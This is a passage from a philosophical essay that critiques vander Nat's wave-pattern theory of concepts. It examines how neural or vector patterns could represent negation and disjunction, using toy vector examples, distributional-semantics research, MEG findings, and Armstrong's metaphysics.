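F also does not distribute over addition, so F×(f + e) is different from F×f + F×e. Vander Nat mentions this only in passing, but logic requires it. Suppose someone knows only that a loaf is not expensive food. If F distributed, the loaf's pattern would contain F×f, and the person would judge that the loaf is not food. Since F doesn't distribute, testing the loaf for "food" gives NULL, which is correct because the loaf might be cheap food or not food at all.

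But the same property prevents the comparison from producing a valid inference. If the person then learns that the thing is expensive, it follows that the thing is not food. The pattern is now e + F×(f + e), which still contains no F×f, so the comparison still gives NULL. The separate operators that handle whole propositions would have to produce the inference.

The property also restricts what F could be physically. F must be nonlinear, because every linear operation distributes over addition. Multiplying waves, as in AM radio, could serve for the reference value δ, but it is linear, so F cannot consist only of multiplying a pattern by a special frequency.

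### Reversing the sign

Vectors have an obvious candidate for an opposite pattern. Reversing the sign of every number in e gives −e = (0,0,−1,−1), and "food that is not expensive" becomes

f + (−e) = (1,1,−1,−1).

The dot product of this pattern with f is 2, and with e it is −2. A reading of 0 would mean that the pattern contains no information about price, so the values 2, −2 and 0 match TRUE, FALSE and NULL. Reversing the sign twice restores the original, as double negation should. Waves can do this as well, since shifting a pure tone by half a cycle turns it upside down. Nature does supply an opposite wave, then, but adding it to the original has an unwelcome result:

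e + (−e) = (0,0,0,0).

If one friend calls a restaurant expensive and another says it isn't, the two claims cancel, and the listener's pattern is the same as if neither had spoken. With the factor F, both e and F×e remain in the sum, so the conflict can at least be detected.

Sign reversal also distributes over addition, since −(f + e) = −f − e. The pattern for "not expensive food" would therefore mean "not food and not expensive". This is false of an inexpensive loaf of bread, which is not expensive food but is still food. De Morgan's rule defines "food or expensive" as "not (not food and not expensive)", which would give −(−f − e) = f + e, the pattern for "food and expensive".

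Many units cannot take negative values. A neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, and the units in the toy example run from 0 to 1. Switching active units off and inactive units on would avoid negative numbers, but it would turn the pattern for "expensive", (0,0,1,1), into (1,1,0,0), which is the pattern for "food". A brain could reserve a second set of units for opposites, which would also stop contradictions from cancelling out, but it would then need connections that link each concept to its opposite.

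Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, propose a less drastic reversal. They argue that something that is not blue is still some colour. They split a word's vector into parts, including one for its domain, such as colour, and one for its value within that domain. Negation changes the sign of the value, and possibly its size, but leaves the domain unchanged. In the toy example, the third unit could stand for "has a price" and the fourth for how high the price is. "Not expensive" would then be (0,0,1,−1), and adding it to e would give (0,0,2,0). The sum is no longer zero, so the pattern still shows that the topic is price. If negation also shrinks the value, a double negative is weaker than the original, which fits the way people use "not not bad".

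Partial reversal is narrower than logical negation, however. A Tuesday is not expensive, but it has no price, so (0,0,1,−1) describes it poorly. *Towards logical negation for compositional distributional semantics* (2020) describes a network that Rimell and colleagues trained to produce an adjective's antonym, which is also narrower than logical negation. In *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives*, Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues (2017) object to Hermann's proposal on practical grounds, because they do not see how to extract separate domain and value features from large collections of text.

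### Removing a component

Search engines need negation for a more modest purpose, to leave out unwanted results. For this, Widdows (2003), in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, proposed removing from one pattern whatever it has in common with another. The formula is

a NOT b = a − [(a · b) / (b · b)] b.

The fraction measures how much of b is in a, and subtracting that much of b leaves a pattern whose dot product with b is zero. Applied to "food" and the overlapping pattern for "fragile", g = (1,0,1,0), it gives

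f NOT g = (1,1,0,0) − ½ (1,0,1,0) = (0.5, 1, −0.5, 0).

The reading for "fragile" falls from 1 to 0. The reading for "food" also falls, from 2 to 1.5, because the two patterns overlap.

The method works well for ambiguous words. Widdows, Kitto and Cohen explain in *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the vector a computer learns for "suit" is a sum of two senses, one for lawsuits and one for clothes. Removing the component along "lawsuit" leaves the clothing sense. An ordinary search with NOT excludes only documents that contain the word "lawsuit", whereas this method also excludes documents that use related words. In experiments by Widdows and Stanley Peters, it reduced the appearance of synonyms and neighbours of the unwanted word by up to 76 per cent compared with the ordinary search.

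But leaving something out is different from denying it. Removing "expensive" from "expensive food" gives (1,1,1,1) − (0,0,1,1) = (1,1,0,0), which is the pattern for "food". The reading for "expensive" is 0, as it would be for food of unknown price. In vander Nat's terms, the result is NULL where a denial should give FALSE. And f NOT e is just f, because the two patterns are orthogonal, so there is nothing to remove. Kruszewski and colleagues add that the method can remove too much. Someone who is Italian but not Roman still shares many properties with Romans, such as speaking Italian.

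The formula also needs two concepts, one to keep and one to remove. *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014) gives the corresponding definition for a single word, whose negation is the set of all patterns orthogonal to it. For e, this means every pattern whose third and fourth numbers add up to zero. The set includes f and Hermann's (0,0,1,−1). It does not include −e, which lies on the same line through the origin as e and so counts as expensive. "Not expensive" is therefore a region of the space, with no single pattern that a brain could activate to think it. Some patterns fall outside both the concept and its negation. The pattern for "fragile" has a dot product of 1 with e, so it is neither a multiple of e nor orthogonal to it. Widdows and colleagues describe such patterns as having some of each.

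Psychologists have a similar difficulty with negated concepts. People can tell that a hammer is not a fruit, but they don't seem to do it by comparing the hammer with a typical non-fruit. In *Quantum structure of negation and conjunction in human thought*, Aerts, Sozzo and Veloz (2015) disagree with some researchers who conclude from this that negated concepts mean little except in combinations, such as "fruits which are not vegetables". They asked 40 colleagues and friends to judge whether items belonged to categories such as "fruits", "not vegetables" and "fruits and not vegetables", and the judgments deviated systematically from classical probability. Their mathematical model has two parts. In one of them, "not fruits" has no content of its own, and its value is the reverse of the judgment about "fruits", which is also how vander Nat treats negated predicates.

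### Pointing to alternatives

In conversation, "not" usually suggests what might be true instead. "This is not a dog, it is a wolf" sounds natural, but "this is not a dog, it is a screwdriver" sounds odd, even though a screwdriver is also not a dog. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore treat negation as pointing to plausible alternatives, which they predict from their similarity to the thing being negated.

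The method measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. In the toy example, the cosine of "expensive" and "fragile" is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5, and the cosine of "expensive" and "food" is 0. Given "not expensive", the method would rank "fragile" above "food". It would rank "expensive" above both, with a cosine of 1, so it needs an extra rule to exclude the negated term.

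To test the idea, Kruszewski and colleagues paired 50 nouns with possible alternatives, making 2,649 pairs, and put each pair into two sentences. In the first, a speaker corrects a mistake about what something is, as with the dog and the wolf. In the second, the speaker says that one thing is missing but the other is present. At least ten people rated the plausibility of each sentence from 1 to 5. The word vectors came from counts of words occurring together in about 2.8 billion words of text. On pairs set aside for testing, the cosine correlated with the average rating at 0.86 for the first sentence and 0.89 for the second. The researchers' own ratings correlated only slightly better, at 0.89 and 0.93.

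These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers discarded over half of the pairs because the raters disagreed too much, which left mostly clear cases. The pairs also included few synonyms, such as "automobile" and "car", which would get a high cosine even though "This is not an automobile, it is a car" makes little sense. Most importantly, the cosine of "dog" and "wolf" is the same with or without "not", so the experiment shows that similarity predicts which alternatives people find plausible, but not how a mind represents the denial.

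*Conversational Negation using Worldly Context in Compositional Distributional Semantics* (2021) tries to supply both. It represents words as matrices, applies a logical negation, and then combines the result with general knowledge about the context the word belongs to. Logical negation alone correlated negatively with people's ratings, because it gives the highest scores to words furthest from the original, while people favour close ones. Adding the context raised the correlation to 0.635 in the best version. Plain similarity achieves a much higher correlation, but it doesn't perform a negation.

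If "not a dog" brings to mind a wolf, a fox and a coyote as rival possibilities, the thinker must have some way of representing alternatives. Such an account of negation would be a problem for vander Nat, who thinks patterns cannot display alternatives.

### What the brain does with "not good"

In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) tested whether the brain represents "not good" the same way as "good", as a weaker version of "good", as "bad", or as something outside the scale from "good" to "bad".

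In their first experiment, 78 people read phrases such as "really not good" one word at a time and moved a cursor to the matching point on a scale from "bad" to "good". For negated phrases, the cursor first moved towards the adjective's end of the scale, between 450 and 580 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. It moved towards the opposite end only from 700 milliseconds. It usually stopped short, so "not good" ended up on the bad side of the scale but closer to the middle than "bad". A second group of 55 people, who received no feedback on their answers, showed the same pattern.

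The researchers then recorded the brain activity of 26 people using magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce. They trained a decoder on phrases without "not" to tell adjectives at the low end of a scale, such as "bad" and "quiet", from those at the high end, such as "good" and "loud". When they tested it on phrases with "not", it still classified the adjectives correctly more often than chance, in four periods between 130 and 550 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. If negation had inverted the representation, the decoder should have classified "bad" in "not bad" as a high adjective.

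This is good evidence against an early inversion. The evidence for weakening is less strong. A second decoder, trained on both kinds of phrase, was less accurate for negated ones, but the difference was significant only between 130 and 190 milliseconds (p = 0.04). The recordings also don't rule out a late inversion. The researchers could not distinguish low adjectives from high ones after 560 milliseconds, whereas in the first experiment the cursor turned towards the opposite meaning at about 700 milliseconds. The pattern behind people's final interpretation may have formed after the adjectives could no longer be decoded.

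For the first half-second, at least, the results count against sign reversal, under which the decoder would classify negated adjectives as their opposites. They also count against removing the adjective's pattern entirely, which would reduce the decoder to chance. They fit better with vander Nat's description of "non-singing", in which the base concept is weakened and the operator makes a separate contribution. In phrases with two modifiers, such as "really not good", the researchers could detect the "not" in brain activity until 720 milliseconds after the adjective appeared, so information about both words was available at once. The same would be true of someone who only remembered reading "not" and "good", so the brief weakening of the adjective's pattern is better evidence that one word acts on the other. Zuanazzi and colleagues also found stronger beta rhythms (12 to 30 cycles per second)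 in sensorimotor areas after negated phrases. Earlier research links these rhythms to inhibition, which would fit a mechanism that suppresses the adjective's pattern.

### More than addition

If activations are never negative, adding a pattern cannot lower the reading for any concept. For example, adding a pattern y changes the reading for "expensive" by y · e, which is at least zero. A brain that negates concepts must therefore do something to their patterns besides adding them.

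Vander Nat found no natural wave phenomenon that corresponds to "not", so he postulates a factor with the effects he needs and leaves its physical basis open. He does the same for "can", with a factor P that turns the pattern for "break" into the pattern for "breakable". His theory therefore already contains two operations that adding waves does not produce, and he cannot consistently reject a third, such as a factor for "or", on that ground alone.

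## The argument that disjunctive concepts cannot be thought

Vander Nat gives the mind three operators for building complex concepts, "and", "not" and "can", but leaves out "or". He says grammar would allow an "or" operator, because it could connect to its parts in the same way as the "and" operator does. But he argues that experience gives people no reason to form disjunctive concepts, that no wave could be the thought of one, and that the usual examples are not really disjunctive.

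### Three arguments

The argument from experience begins with what concepts do. For vander Nat, a concept is a hub that connects memories and other concepts. "Expensive food" is clearly such a hub, because most people remember instances of it and have things to say about it in particular. He thinks "food or expensive" could not be one:

1. A concept exists only as a node with lasting connections to memories and to other concepts.
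2. These connections form only if the person has some use for grouping the remembered things, or if some regularity of experience holds for them.
3. Nobody has a use for a group that contains bananas, mashed potatoes, a Rolls-Royce and a new office building, and no regularity holds for whatever is food or expensive.
4. So nobody has the concept "food or expensive".

A logical argument supports the claim about regularities better than the odd list of examples does. "Whatever is food or expensive is taxed" is true exactly when all food is taxed and all expensive things are taxed. So any exceptionless rule that holds for a disjunctive concept already holds for each of its two components. A conjunctive concept can support a new rule, since a country might tax all expensive food without taxing bread or cars. Anyone who already has the concepts "food" and "expensive" would learn no new rules of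 this kind by forming "food or expensive", though one connection could then replace two.

Even so, this argument concerns only lasting concepts, and vander Nat allows people to think "yellow telephone" for a moment without having a lasting concept of it. To show that nobody can think "food or expensive" even for a moment, he needs the argument from waves:

1. To think a concept is to have its wave pattern active.
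2. The wave pattern of a complex concept consists of the patterns of its parts, combined in some way.
3. Adding is the only way of building complex waves that nature provides.
4. A sum contains its components together and never displays them as alternatives.
5. So no wave pattern is the thought "food or expensive", and nobody can think it.

The argument from definitions deals with familiar concepts that look disjunctive. "Parent" seems to mean "mother or father", and "eating utensil" seems to mean "knife, fork, spoon or chopsticks". Vander Nat grants that these lists correctly describe which things fall under the concepts, but he denies that they are definitions:

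1. A definition must fit every imaginable case, and it must not define a concept in terms of itself.
2. Some of the lists don't fit every imaginable case, because somebody could invent an eating utensil that is none of the four.
3. The lists are also circular. A senator is a member of Congress who sits in the Senate, and a knife is a sharp-bladed tool for eating, so the items on each list already contain the concept that the list should define.
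4. So none of the proposed examples is a disjunctively defined concept.

The last step depends on which examples are chosen. Vander Nat lists six and says we can find more by thinking of a category and listing the types of thing that belong to it. The items in any example found this way will share that category, so the charge of circularity will always succeed. A fair test needs a concept whose alternatives people can define without mentioning the concept itself.

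### Jade and the baseball strike

It helps to see why vander Nat's treatment of "parent" works. If a mother is a female parent and a father is a male parent, then "mother or father" means "(female and parent) or (male and parent)". Logic allows us to take out the common part, which gives

parent and (female or male).

If every parent is one or the other, the bracket excludes nobody and we can drop it. A counterexample would have to be a concept whose bracket we can't drop.

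Jade is a candidate. Gemmologists use the word for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, while nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium. A mineralogist can define either one without mentioning jade or the other mineral. Both are tough, often green, and suitable for carving, but so are some varieties of serpentine, which gemmologists count as an imitation. These shared properties are therefore not enough to define jade.

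Vander Nat could reply that people carved jade for thousands of years before nineteenth-century chemists found that it was two minerals. On this view, "jade" means something like "tough green stone for carving", and chemists discovered which stones fit the definition. For many people the concept may be vaguer, such as "some kind of green ornamental stone". Vander Nat calls such a structure, which the thinker knows to be incomplete, a quasi-concept. He also allows a word to acquire a second meaning, so "jade" might now stand for two separate concepts.

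These replies fit many speakers, but not a gemmologist who has tested a carving and ruled out serpentine and glass, and doesn't yet know whether it is jadeite or nephrite. She knows that it is jade. She can't mean only that it is a tough green stone, because serpentine could be that too. Nor can she mean that it is jadeite, or that it is nephrite, because she doesn't know which it is. Vander Nat's best remaining reply is that she is thinking a disjunctive proposition, "it is jadeite, or it is nephrite", and has no single concept for both.

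The baseball strike is harder for him to explain away. Under the rules, a pitch is a strike if the batter swings and misses, or if he doesn't swing and the ball passes through the strike zone. Further clauses cover certain foul balls and pitches that touch the batter. The strike zone is a region above home plate whose height depends on the batter's body, so people can locate it without knowing what a strike is. One clause about foul balls mentions how many strikes the batter already has, but the two main clauses aren't circular. The list can't be too narrow either, because the people who write the rules decide what counts as a strike. The only obvious part the clauses share is "pitch", which also covers the pitches that umpires call balls.

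The argument from experience does not apply to strikes either. Fans remember strikes of both kinds, know that three of them put a batter out, and expect a batter with two strikes to play differently. These are the kinds of memories and regularities that vander Nat could not find for "food or expensive".

Vander Nat might say that "strike" really means "pitch that counts against the batter", and that the list only describes when this happens. That may be all a casual fan has in mind. But an umpire can't use this meaning to decide whether a pitch is a strike, because his decision is what makes the pitch count. He has to go by the swing and the path of the ball. Vander Nat's own criterion is that whenever someone recognises something in some way, the corresponding concept is active, so the umpire must have a concept that responds to either kind of evidence.

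A more plausible reply is that the umpire's node for "strike" has several incoming connections, including ones from "swing and miss" and "through the zone", each strong enough to activate the node alone. But then the node works like the "or" unit of McCulloch and Pitts. This would take only a small change to Vander Nat's illustration, in which a concept has a threshold of 1 and a typical learned connection delivers 0.9, so activating the concept takes two connections at once. If each connection delivered 1.1, one would be enough. The wave for "strike" might then contain neither alternative, which would be consistent with the argument from waves, but the concept would still apply to whatever falls under at least one of them.

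The theory has a similar problem with simple concepts. Vander Nat defines "blue" by a range of shades that includes azure, and supposes that a simple concept has the same pattern as whatever defines it. If the pattern for "blue" were the sum of the patterns for every shade, an azure sky would not count as blue, because his comparison gives TRUE only if every part of the predicate's pattern is present in the subject's. Any one of the shades must therefore be able to match the pattern for "blue". He could answer that neighbouring shades resemble each other, while bananas and office buildings do not. That explains why people group shades of blue together and don't group food with expensive things, but it doesn't show that a mind cannot group unlike things.

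### Armstrong on disjunctive universals

Vander Nat's contrast between "and" and "or" has a precedent in metaphysics. In *Universals* (1989), David Armstrong defends the view that things with the same property have something identical in them, which philosophers call a universal. He accepts conjunctive universals but rejects disjunctive ones.

Armstrong considers two objects, one with electric charge C but not mass M, and the other with mass M but not charge C. Both satisfy "has charge C or mass M", but he denies that this gives them anything identical. He also argues that satisfying "C or M" adds nothing to an object's causal powers. An object with charge C repels objects with a like charge, and it can do nothing more because it also satisfies the disjunction. Conjunctions pass both tests. Everything with both C and M has the same two factors in it, and together these may have effects beyond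 the sum of their separate effects. This resembles vander Nat's point that people have things to say about expensive food in particular.

A defender of disjunctive universals could insist that the two objects do have something identical, namely the universal "C or M". Meinertsen (2020), in *Against Disjunctive Properties*, admits that Armstrong gives no serious argument against this reply in the passage and has to rely on the rest of his metaphysics. Meinertsen sides with Armstrong and answers two other critics.

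Louise Antony's example is the description "cow or bull", which applies to animals that have something in common, their species. Meinertsen replies that a cow is a female domesticated bovine and a bull is a male one, so the two properties are not distinct in the way Armstrong's argument requires. If someone says that cows and bulls also have "male or female" in common, Meinertsen takes out a further common part, "organism", and is willing to continue indefinitely. Vander Nat treats "parent" in the same way. The method has the same limit in both cases, because each step leaves a disjunction, which can be dropped only if it excludes nothing. "Male or female" excludes some organisms, such as bacteria.

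Alan Penczek's example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and also at triangular things. It sees a red triangle and pecks. It would still have pecked if the object had been only red or only triangular, but not if it had been neither, so Penczek concludes that the pigeon pecked because the object was red or triangular. Meinertsen objects that this is a fact about how to explain the peck, which is different from identifying the property that caused it. Even as an explanation, it leaves open whether the pigeon has one concept or two separate habits, and the umpire example is hard to interpret for the same reason.

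Armstrong's position supports vander Nat less than their shared asymmetry suggests. Armstrong rejects negative universals for the same two reasons he rejects disjunctive ones. He sees nothing identical in all things that lack charge C, and he finds it strange to suppose that absences cause anything. Vander Nat accepts negative concepts, and uses one to define "bachelor", so he can't adopt Armstrong's standard without losing part of his own theory. Armstrong also warns against assuming that every description has a matching universal. He considers "either having charge C or having mass M" a perfectly good predicate, so people could have disjunctive concepts in a world without disjunctive universals.

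Another of Meinertsen's arguments shows why the world and the mind may differ here. If a thing is F or G, he reasons, its being F or its being G is enough to make the disjunction true, so we needn't suppose that there is a disjunctive fact as well. (He accepts that the same reasoning rules out conjunctive properties, which Armstrong wants to keep.) The gemmologist's carving is made of one definite mineral, so it needs no disjunctive fact. But she knows that it is jadeite or nephrite without knowing which, so something in her mind has to represent the two possibilities without settling on either.

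### Building "or" from "and" and "not"

The examples of jade and strikes don't refute the argument from waves, because it doesn't depend on which groupings are useful or natural. The argument's weakest premise is that nature builds complex waves only by adding. In vander Nat's own theory, the reference value δ and the factors F ("not") and P ("can") already change waves by some other means. Since each of these operations modifies a single wave, he could narrow the premise to the claim that adding is the only way to join two waves into one. "Or" would then be impossible because it joins two concepts, even though "not" and "can" are possible.

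But De Morgan's law builds "or" out of "and" and "not", without any new way of joining. Vander Nat does not consider this possibility for concepts, and the working below is not his, though it follows his rules. "Food or expensive" is equivalent to "not (not food and not expensive)". The patterns for "not food" and "not expensive" are F×f and F×e. Their conjunction is the sum F×f + F×e, and negating this sum gives

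F×(F×f + F×e).

What this pattern amounts to depends on how F behaves. Suppose first that F distributes over addition and that applying it twice restores the original pattern. Then

F×(F×f + F×e) = F×F×f + F×F×e = f + e.

This is the pattern for "expensive food", so "or" has become "and". A person with this concept would apply it to a white truffle but not to a loaf of bread.

Suppose that F does not distribute, but that applying it twice still restores the original. Then the pattern can't be f + e. If it were, applying F to both sides would give F×f + F×e = F×(f + e), which would mean that F distributes. The pattern is therefore different from the one for "expensive food", and it uses only operations that vander Nat accepts. He can avoid the collapse only by allowing a pattern for the disjunction.

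Vander Nat is committed to the second option, since his F does not distribute. He might still refuse to apply F to a complex pattern, but one of his own examples does exactly that. He defines a princess as a royal person who is not male, and uses this to explain why a prince is not a princess. If p, r and m are the patterns for "person", "royal" and "male", the pattern for "princess" is p + r + F×m, and the pattern for "not a princess" is

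F×(p + r + F×m).

By De Morgan's law, "not a princess" applies to whatever is not a person, not royal, or male. It is therefore a disjunctive concept, as is the negation of any other conjunction.

Vander Nat's rule for judging negated predicates also gives the right answers for "food or expensive". The rule removes the predicate's outermost "not", which leaves F×f + F×e, "not food and not expensive". It then compares the subject with this pattern and swaps TRUE and FALSE.

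| What the person knows about the thing | Comparison with F×f + F×e | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| It is food, and its price is unknown | disagreement | TRUE |
| It is expensive, and it is not food | disagreement | TRUE |
| It is food and it is expensive | disagreement | TRUE |
| It is neither food nor expensive | agreement | FALSE |
| It is not food, and its price is unknown | indifference | NULL |
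| Nothing | indifference | NULL |

In the first row, the f in the subject's pattern clashes with F×f. In the fifth row, the subject's pattern contains F×f but neither e nor F×e, so it neither clashes nor matches completely. These are the values that "food or expensive" should have, including NULL where the answer depends on an unknown price.

Vander Nat could reply that concepts are not closed under their operators, so having "food" and "expensive" does not guarantee having every combination of them. He can fairly say that nobody has a permanent node for F×(F×f + F×e). But this supports only the claim that the concept does not exist, and the argument from waves was supposed to show that nobody can think it. He allows that people can think even "eats only non-yellow non-apples" without a stored concept, and "everything except what is neither food nor expensive" is hardly more difficult.

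A better reply for him is that two concepts can apply to the same things and still be different. His own list of triangles has separate entries for "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle", since one is defined by its sides and the other by its angles. In the same way, someone who thinks "not (not food and not expensive)" may be thinking a negated conjunction, not a disjunction, and might grasp one without noticing that it is equivalent to the other. If a disjunctive concept has to contain an "or" operator or display its two alternatives side by side, De Morgan's law doesn't provide one. But then the conclusion is much weaker than it first seemed, because people could still have a single thought that is true of bread, truffles and Rolls-Royces and false of pebbles, as long as the thought didn't have that particular internal form.

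### Disjunctive propositions

Vander Nat accepts that people can think "it is expensive, or it is fashionable". He distinguishes this from a disjunctive concept because the "or" joins two whole propositions, and because the structure lasts only about as long as it takes to say the sentence, whereas concepts are permanent.

The operator for propositions works on truth-values. Vander Nat ranks TRUE above FALSE, and "P or Q" gets the higher of the two values. If one value is NULL, the system can replace it with TRUE and then with FALSE and check whether the result changes. Suppose a person knows that a coat is expensive but not whether it is fashionable. "It is expensive, or it is fashionable" is TRUE under both replacements, so its value is TRUE. The same procedure gives TRUE for "Abe Lincoln collected stamps, or else he didn't", even for someone who doesn't know which. The pattern from De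 Morgan's law can't give this last result, because comparing "expensive or not expensive" with an object of unknown price gives only NULL.

This procedure explains how a person could judge a disjunctive proposition, but not what it is to think one. The thought's short life doesn't justify this omission, because "yellow telephone" is just as short-lived and vander Nat gives a wave for it. He also gives a wave for the simple proposition "Sam walks", but none for a disjunctive proposition. The wave for "Sam walks" is the sum of the patterns for Sam, for walking, and for whatever else comes to mind about Sam, all marked with the same reference value.

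The obvious candidate is the sum of the waves for its two parts. If c, e and s stand for "coat", "expensive" and "stylish", this would be

(δ×c + δ×e) + (δ×c + δ×s).

But "the coat is expensive, and it is stylish" would have the same sum. The operators for "and" and "or" calculate truth-values differently, but when both parts are true, the values are also the same. If a thought were only its wave, thinking that a coat is expensive or stylish would then be the same as thinking that it is both.

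Vander Nat could say that the two thoughts differ in which operator node is active. That is reasonable, but it removes the grounds for treating concepts differently from propositions. If an active operator can turn a sum of two propositions into a disjunction, another operator could do the same for a sum of two concepts.

Joining whole propositions is also not enough for thoughts about many objects. In the shop that sells only bread and diamond rings, "everything here is food" and "everything here is expensive" are both FALSE, so the higher of their values is FALSE, although everything in the shop is food or expensive. The gemmologist would have the same problem with a display case containing both kinds of jade.

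Vander Nat could have the thinker go through the objects one at a time and judge of each, "It is food or it is expensive." His structure for "all" applies a predicate to each object in turn, but he describes the predicate as a concept and doesn't explain how a disjunction of propositions could take its place. He could instead use a sentence his theory already covers, "It is not the case that something here is not food and not expensive." This gives the right answer, because every item in the shop clashes with "not food" or with "not expensive". But the sentence gets its disjunctive meaning from De Morgan's law, so he would be using the law to express in propositions what he says nobody can think as a concept.

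Vander Nat briefly considers a different basis for disjunctive thought, in which a mind might divide its domain of thought into two alternative "tableaux". The gemmologist could work out in one tableau what follows if the carving is jadeite, and in the other what follows if it is nephrite. He suggests that conditional thought might similarly use one extra tableau headed by a hypothesis. He calls both ideas genuine possibilities about which nothing is known, and requires only that they produce the same truth-values as his operators. If minds do have tableaux, they can display alternatives without any single wave doing so, and he gives no reason why the alternatives would have to be whole propositions.

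## How a neural pattern can stand for alternatives

Vander Nat's tableaux would keep two alternatives apart by giving each its own workspace. More simply, one pattern could stand for both alternatives because of how later neurons respond to it. Even f + e, his pattern for "expensive food", can stand for alternatives in this way.

### One sum, two thresholds

Suppose a unit has weights (1,1,1,1), the sum f + e, and receives the pattern for the object a person is looking at. Its net input is the reading for "food" plus the reading for "expensive".

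| Object | Pattern | Net input | Threshold 3 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a loaf of bread | (1,1,0,0) | 2 | inactive | active |
| a Rolls-Royce | (0,0,1,1) | 2 | inactive | active |
| a white truffle | (1,1,1,1) | 4 | active | active |
| a pebble | (0,0,0,0) | 0 | inactive | inactive |

With a threshold of 3, the unit responds only to the truffle, so it computes "and". Lowering the threshold to 1 without changing the weights makes it respond to everything except the pebble, so it computes "or". This is a McCulloch–Pitts unit whose inputs are patterns over several units.

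The sum can also be a pattern of activity instead of a list of weights, because the dot product is the same in either order. A shopper might keep f + e active as a description of what she wants while her brain compares it with each object on the shelves. She will stop at everything that is food or expensive if she accepts a partial match, but only at expensive food if she requires a full match.

Thresholds can also express requirements between "or" and "and". If three orthogonal patterns each contribute 2, thresholds of 1, 3 and 5 stand for "at least one", "at least two" and "all three". But no single threshold can express "food or expensive, but not both", because the unit would have to respond to an input of 2 and not to an input of 4. This requires a second unit that detects an input of 4 and inhibits the first. Overlap between patterns still causes errors, since a glass vase with the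 pattern for "fragile", (1,0,1,0), would also activate the "or" unit.

Vander Nat is right that nothing in (1,1,1,1) marks "food" and "expensive" as alternatives, but nothing marks them as joined either, as with his loudly spoken "cat". The sum seems conjunctive because a decoder can recover both parts, but that is only one way of reading it. If we let a decoder supply the "and", he needs a reason why we can't let a different decoder supply the "or".

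### Sums as sets

Engineers already use sums in both ways. In high-dimensional computing, which Pentti Kanerva and Tony Plate helped develop, each item is a random pattern over thousands of units, and the sum of several patterns can serve as a set. The system tests whether an item belongs to the set by taking the dot product of the item's pattern with the sum.

This works because random patterns are nearly orthogonal when there are many units. Suppose each pattern has 10,000 numbers, each randomly 1 or −1. The dot product of a pattern with itself is 10,000, while the dot product of two different patterns is typically within a few hundred of zero. For a set of ten items, a member gives a reading near 10,000 and a non-member gives a reading near 0, with random errors of about 300. A cut-off at 5,000 will almost never misclassify an item. With a thousand items in the set, the errors grow to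 about 3,200, and the same cut-off misclassifies about 6 per cent of members and non-members.

Such a system needs fewer units than it would if its activity patterns had to be strictly independent. Nilsson (2026) points out in *Information Processing by Neuron Populations in the Central Nervous System* that patterns can be distinguishable without being orthogonal or linearly independent, and that the number of distinguishable patterns can grow exponentially with the number of units.

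Testing for set membership is a disjunctive operation, since a carving belongs to the set {jadeite, nephrite} if and only if it is jadeite or nephrite. If j and n are the neural patterns for the two minerals, a gemmologist's concept of jade could therefore be the sum j + n.

Vander Nat's own comparison gives a different answer because it tests whether the subject's pattern contains the whole predicate pattern, so a carving would have to be both jadeite and nephrite to match j + n. If the brain instead checked whether the subject's mineral was part of the predicate's pattern, either mineral would be enough. This check would have to ignore the carving's shape and colour, which are not in j + n. Predicates such as "expensive food" would still require the original comparison, because the subject must be both expensive and food.

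The sum j + n represents a set, but it doesn't specify whether the items in the set go together or are alternatives. A shopping list and a menu can contain the same items, but a shopper means to get all of them and a diner to choose one. To represent the gemmologist's uncertainty about which mineral she is holding, a pattern also has to carry information about how likely each alternative is.

### Patterns that encode probabilities

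Suppose that four units stand for bread, caviar, diamonds and gravel, and that each unit's activity is the probability of that item. Someone who knows only that a parcel contains food might have the pattern (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Someone who knows only that it contains something expensive might have (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Averaging the two gives

½ (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) + ½ (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) = (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0).

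The average is the right pattern if a coin toss decided whether the sender would choose some food or something expensive. Like the logical disjunction "food or expensive", it rules out gravel and leaves the other three items possible. But it also gives caviar twice the probability of each of the other two, because caviar falls under both concepts, whereas logical disjunction does not weight the possibilities.

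Multiplying the two patterns unit by unit gives (0, 0.25, 0, 0). Rescaling this so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives (0, 1, 0, 0), which means the parcel certainly contains caviar. This is the pattern for "food and expensive". If two concepts have no examples in common, the product is zero everywhere and cannot be rescaled, which is appropriate for a contradiction.

In this code, then, addition followed by rescaling produces "either", and "both" requires multiplication. That is the reverse of vander Nat's theory.

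Other codes support his view. The number of impulses a neuron fires varies even when the stimulus is the same. In 2006 Wei Ji Ma and colleagues showed that, if this variability is roughly Poisson, a population's activity can encode the logarithms of probabilities. Adding logarithms multiplies the numbers they stand for. So when one population carries visual evidence about an object and another carries auditory evidence about it, adding their activity combines the evidence correctly.

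A simplified version of this code makes each item's probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its unit's activity. For example, the patterns (2,2,0,0) for "food" and (0,2,2,0) for "expensive" add up to (2,4,2,0), which has a different meaning in each of the two codes.

| | bread | caviar | diamonds | gravel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity in the sum | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability, if proportional to activity | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
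| Probability, if proportional to 2 to the power of activity | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The middle row is the average of the two original distributions, so it means "either", and the bottom row is their rescaled product, so it means "both". Bread keeps some probability in the bottom row because, in the exponential code, each original pattern gives some probability to everything. Doubling the activity in (2,2,0,0) changes nothing in the proportional code, where only the ratios count, but in the exponential code it raises the combined probability of bread and caviar from 80 to 94 per cent.

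The exponential code can still represent "food or expensive". Averaging the probabilities for "food" and "expensive" gives (0.25, 0.4, 0.25, 0.1), and the activity pattern (1.32, 2, 1.32, 0) encodes these averages. But no weighted sum of the patterns for "food" and "expensive" produces that pattern. In this code, vander Nat would be right that adding patterns yields conjunctions, but wrong to infer that no pattern could be the thought of a disjunction.

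### Two lamps, or one lamp in either place

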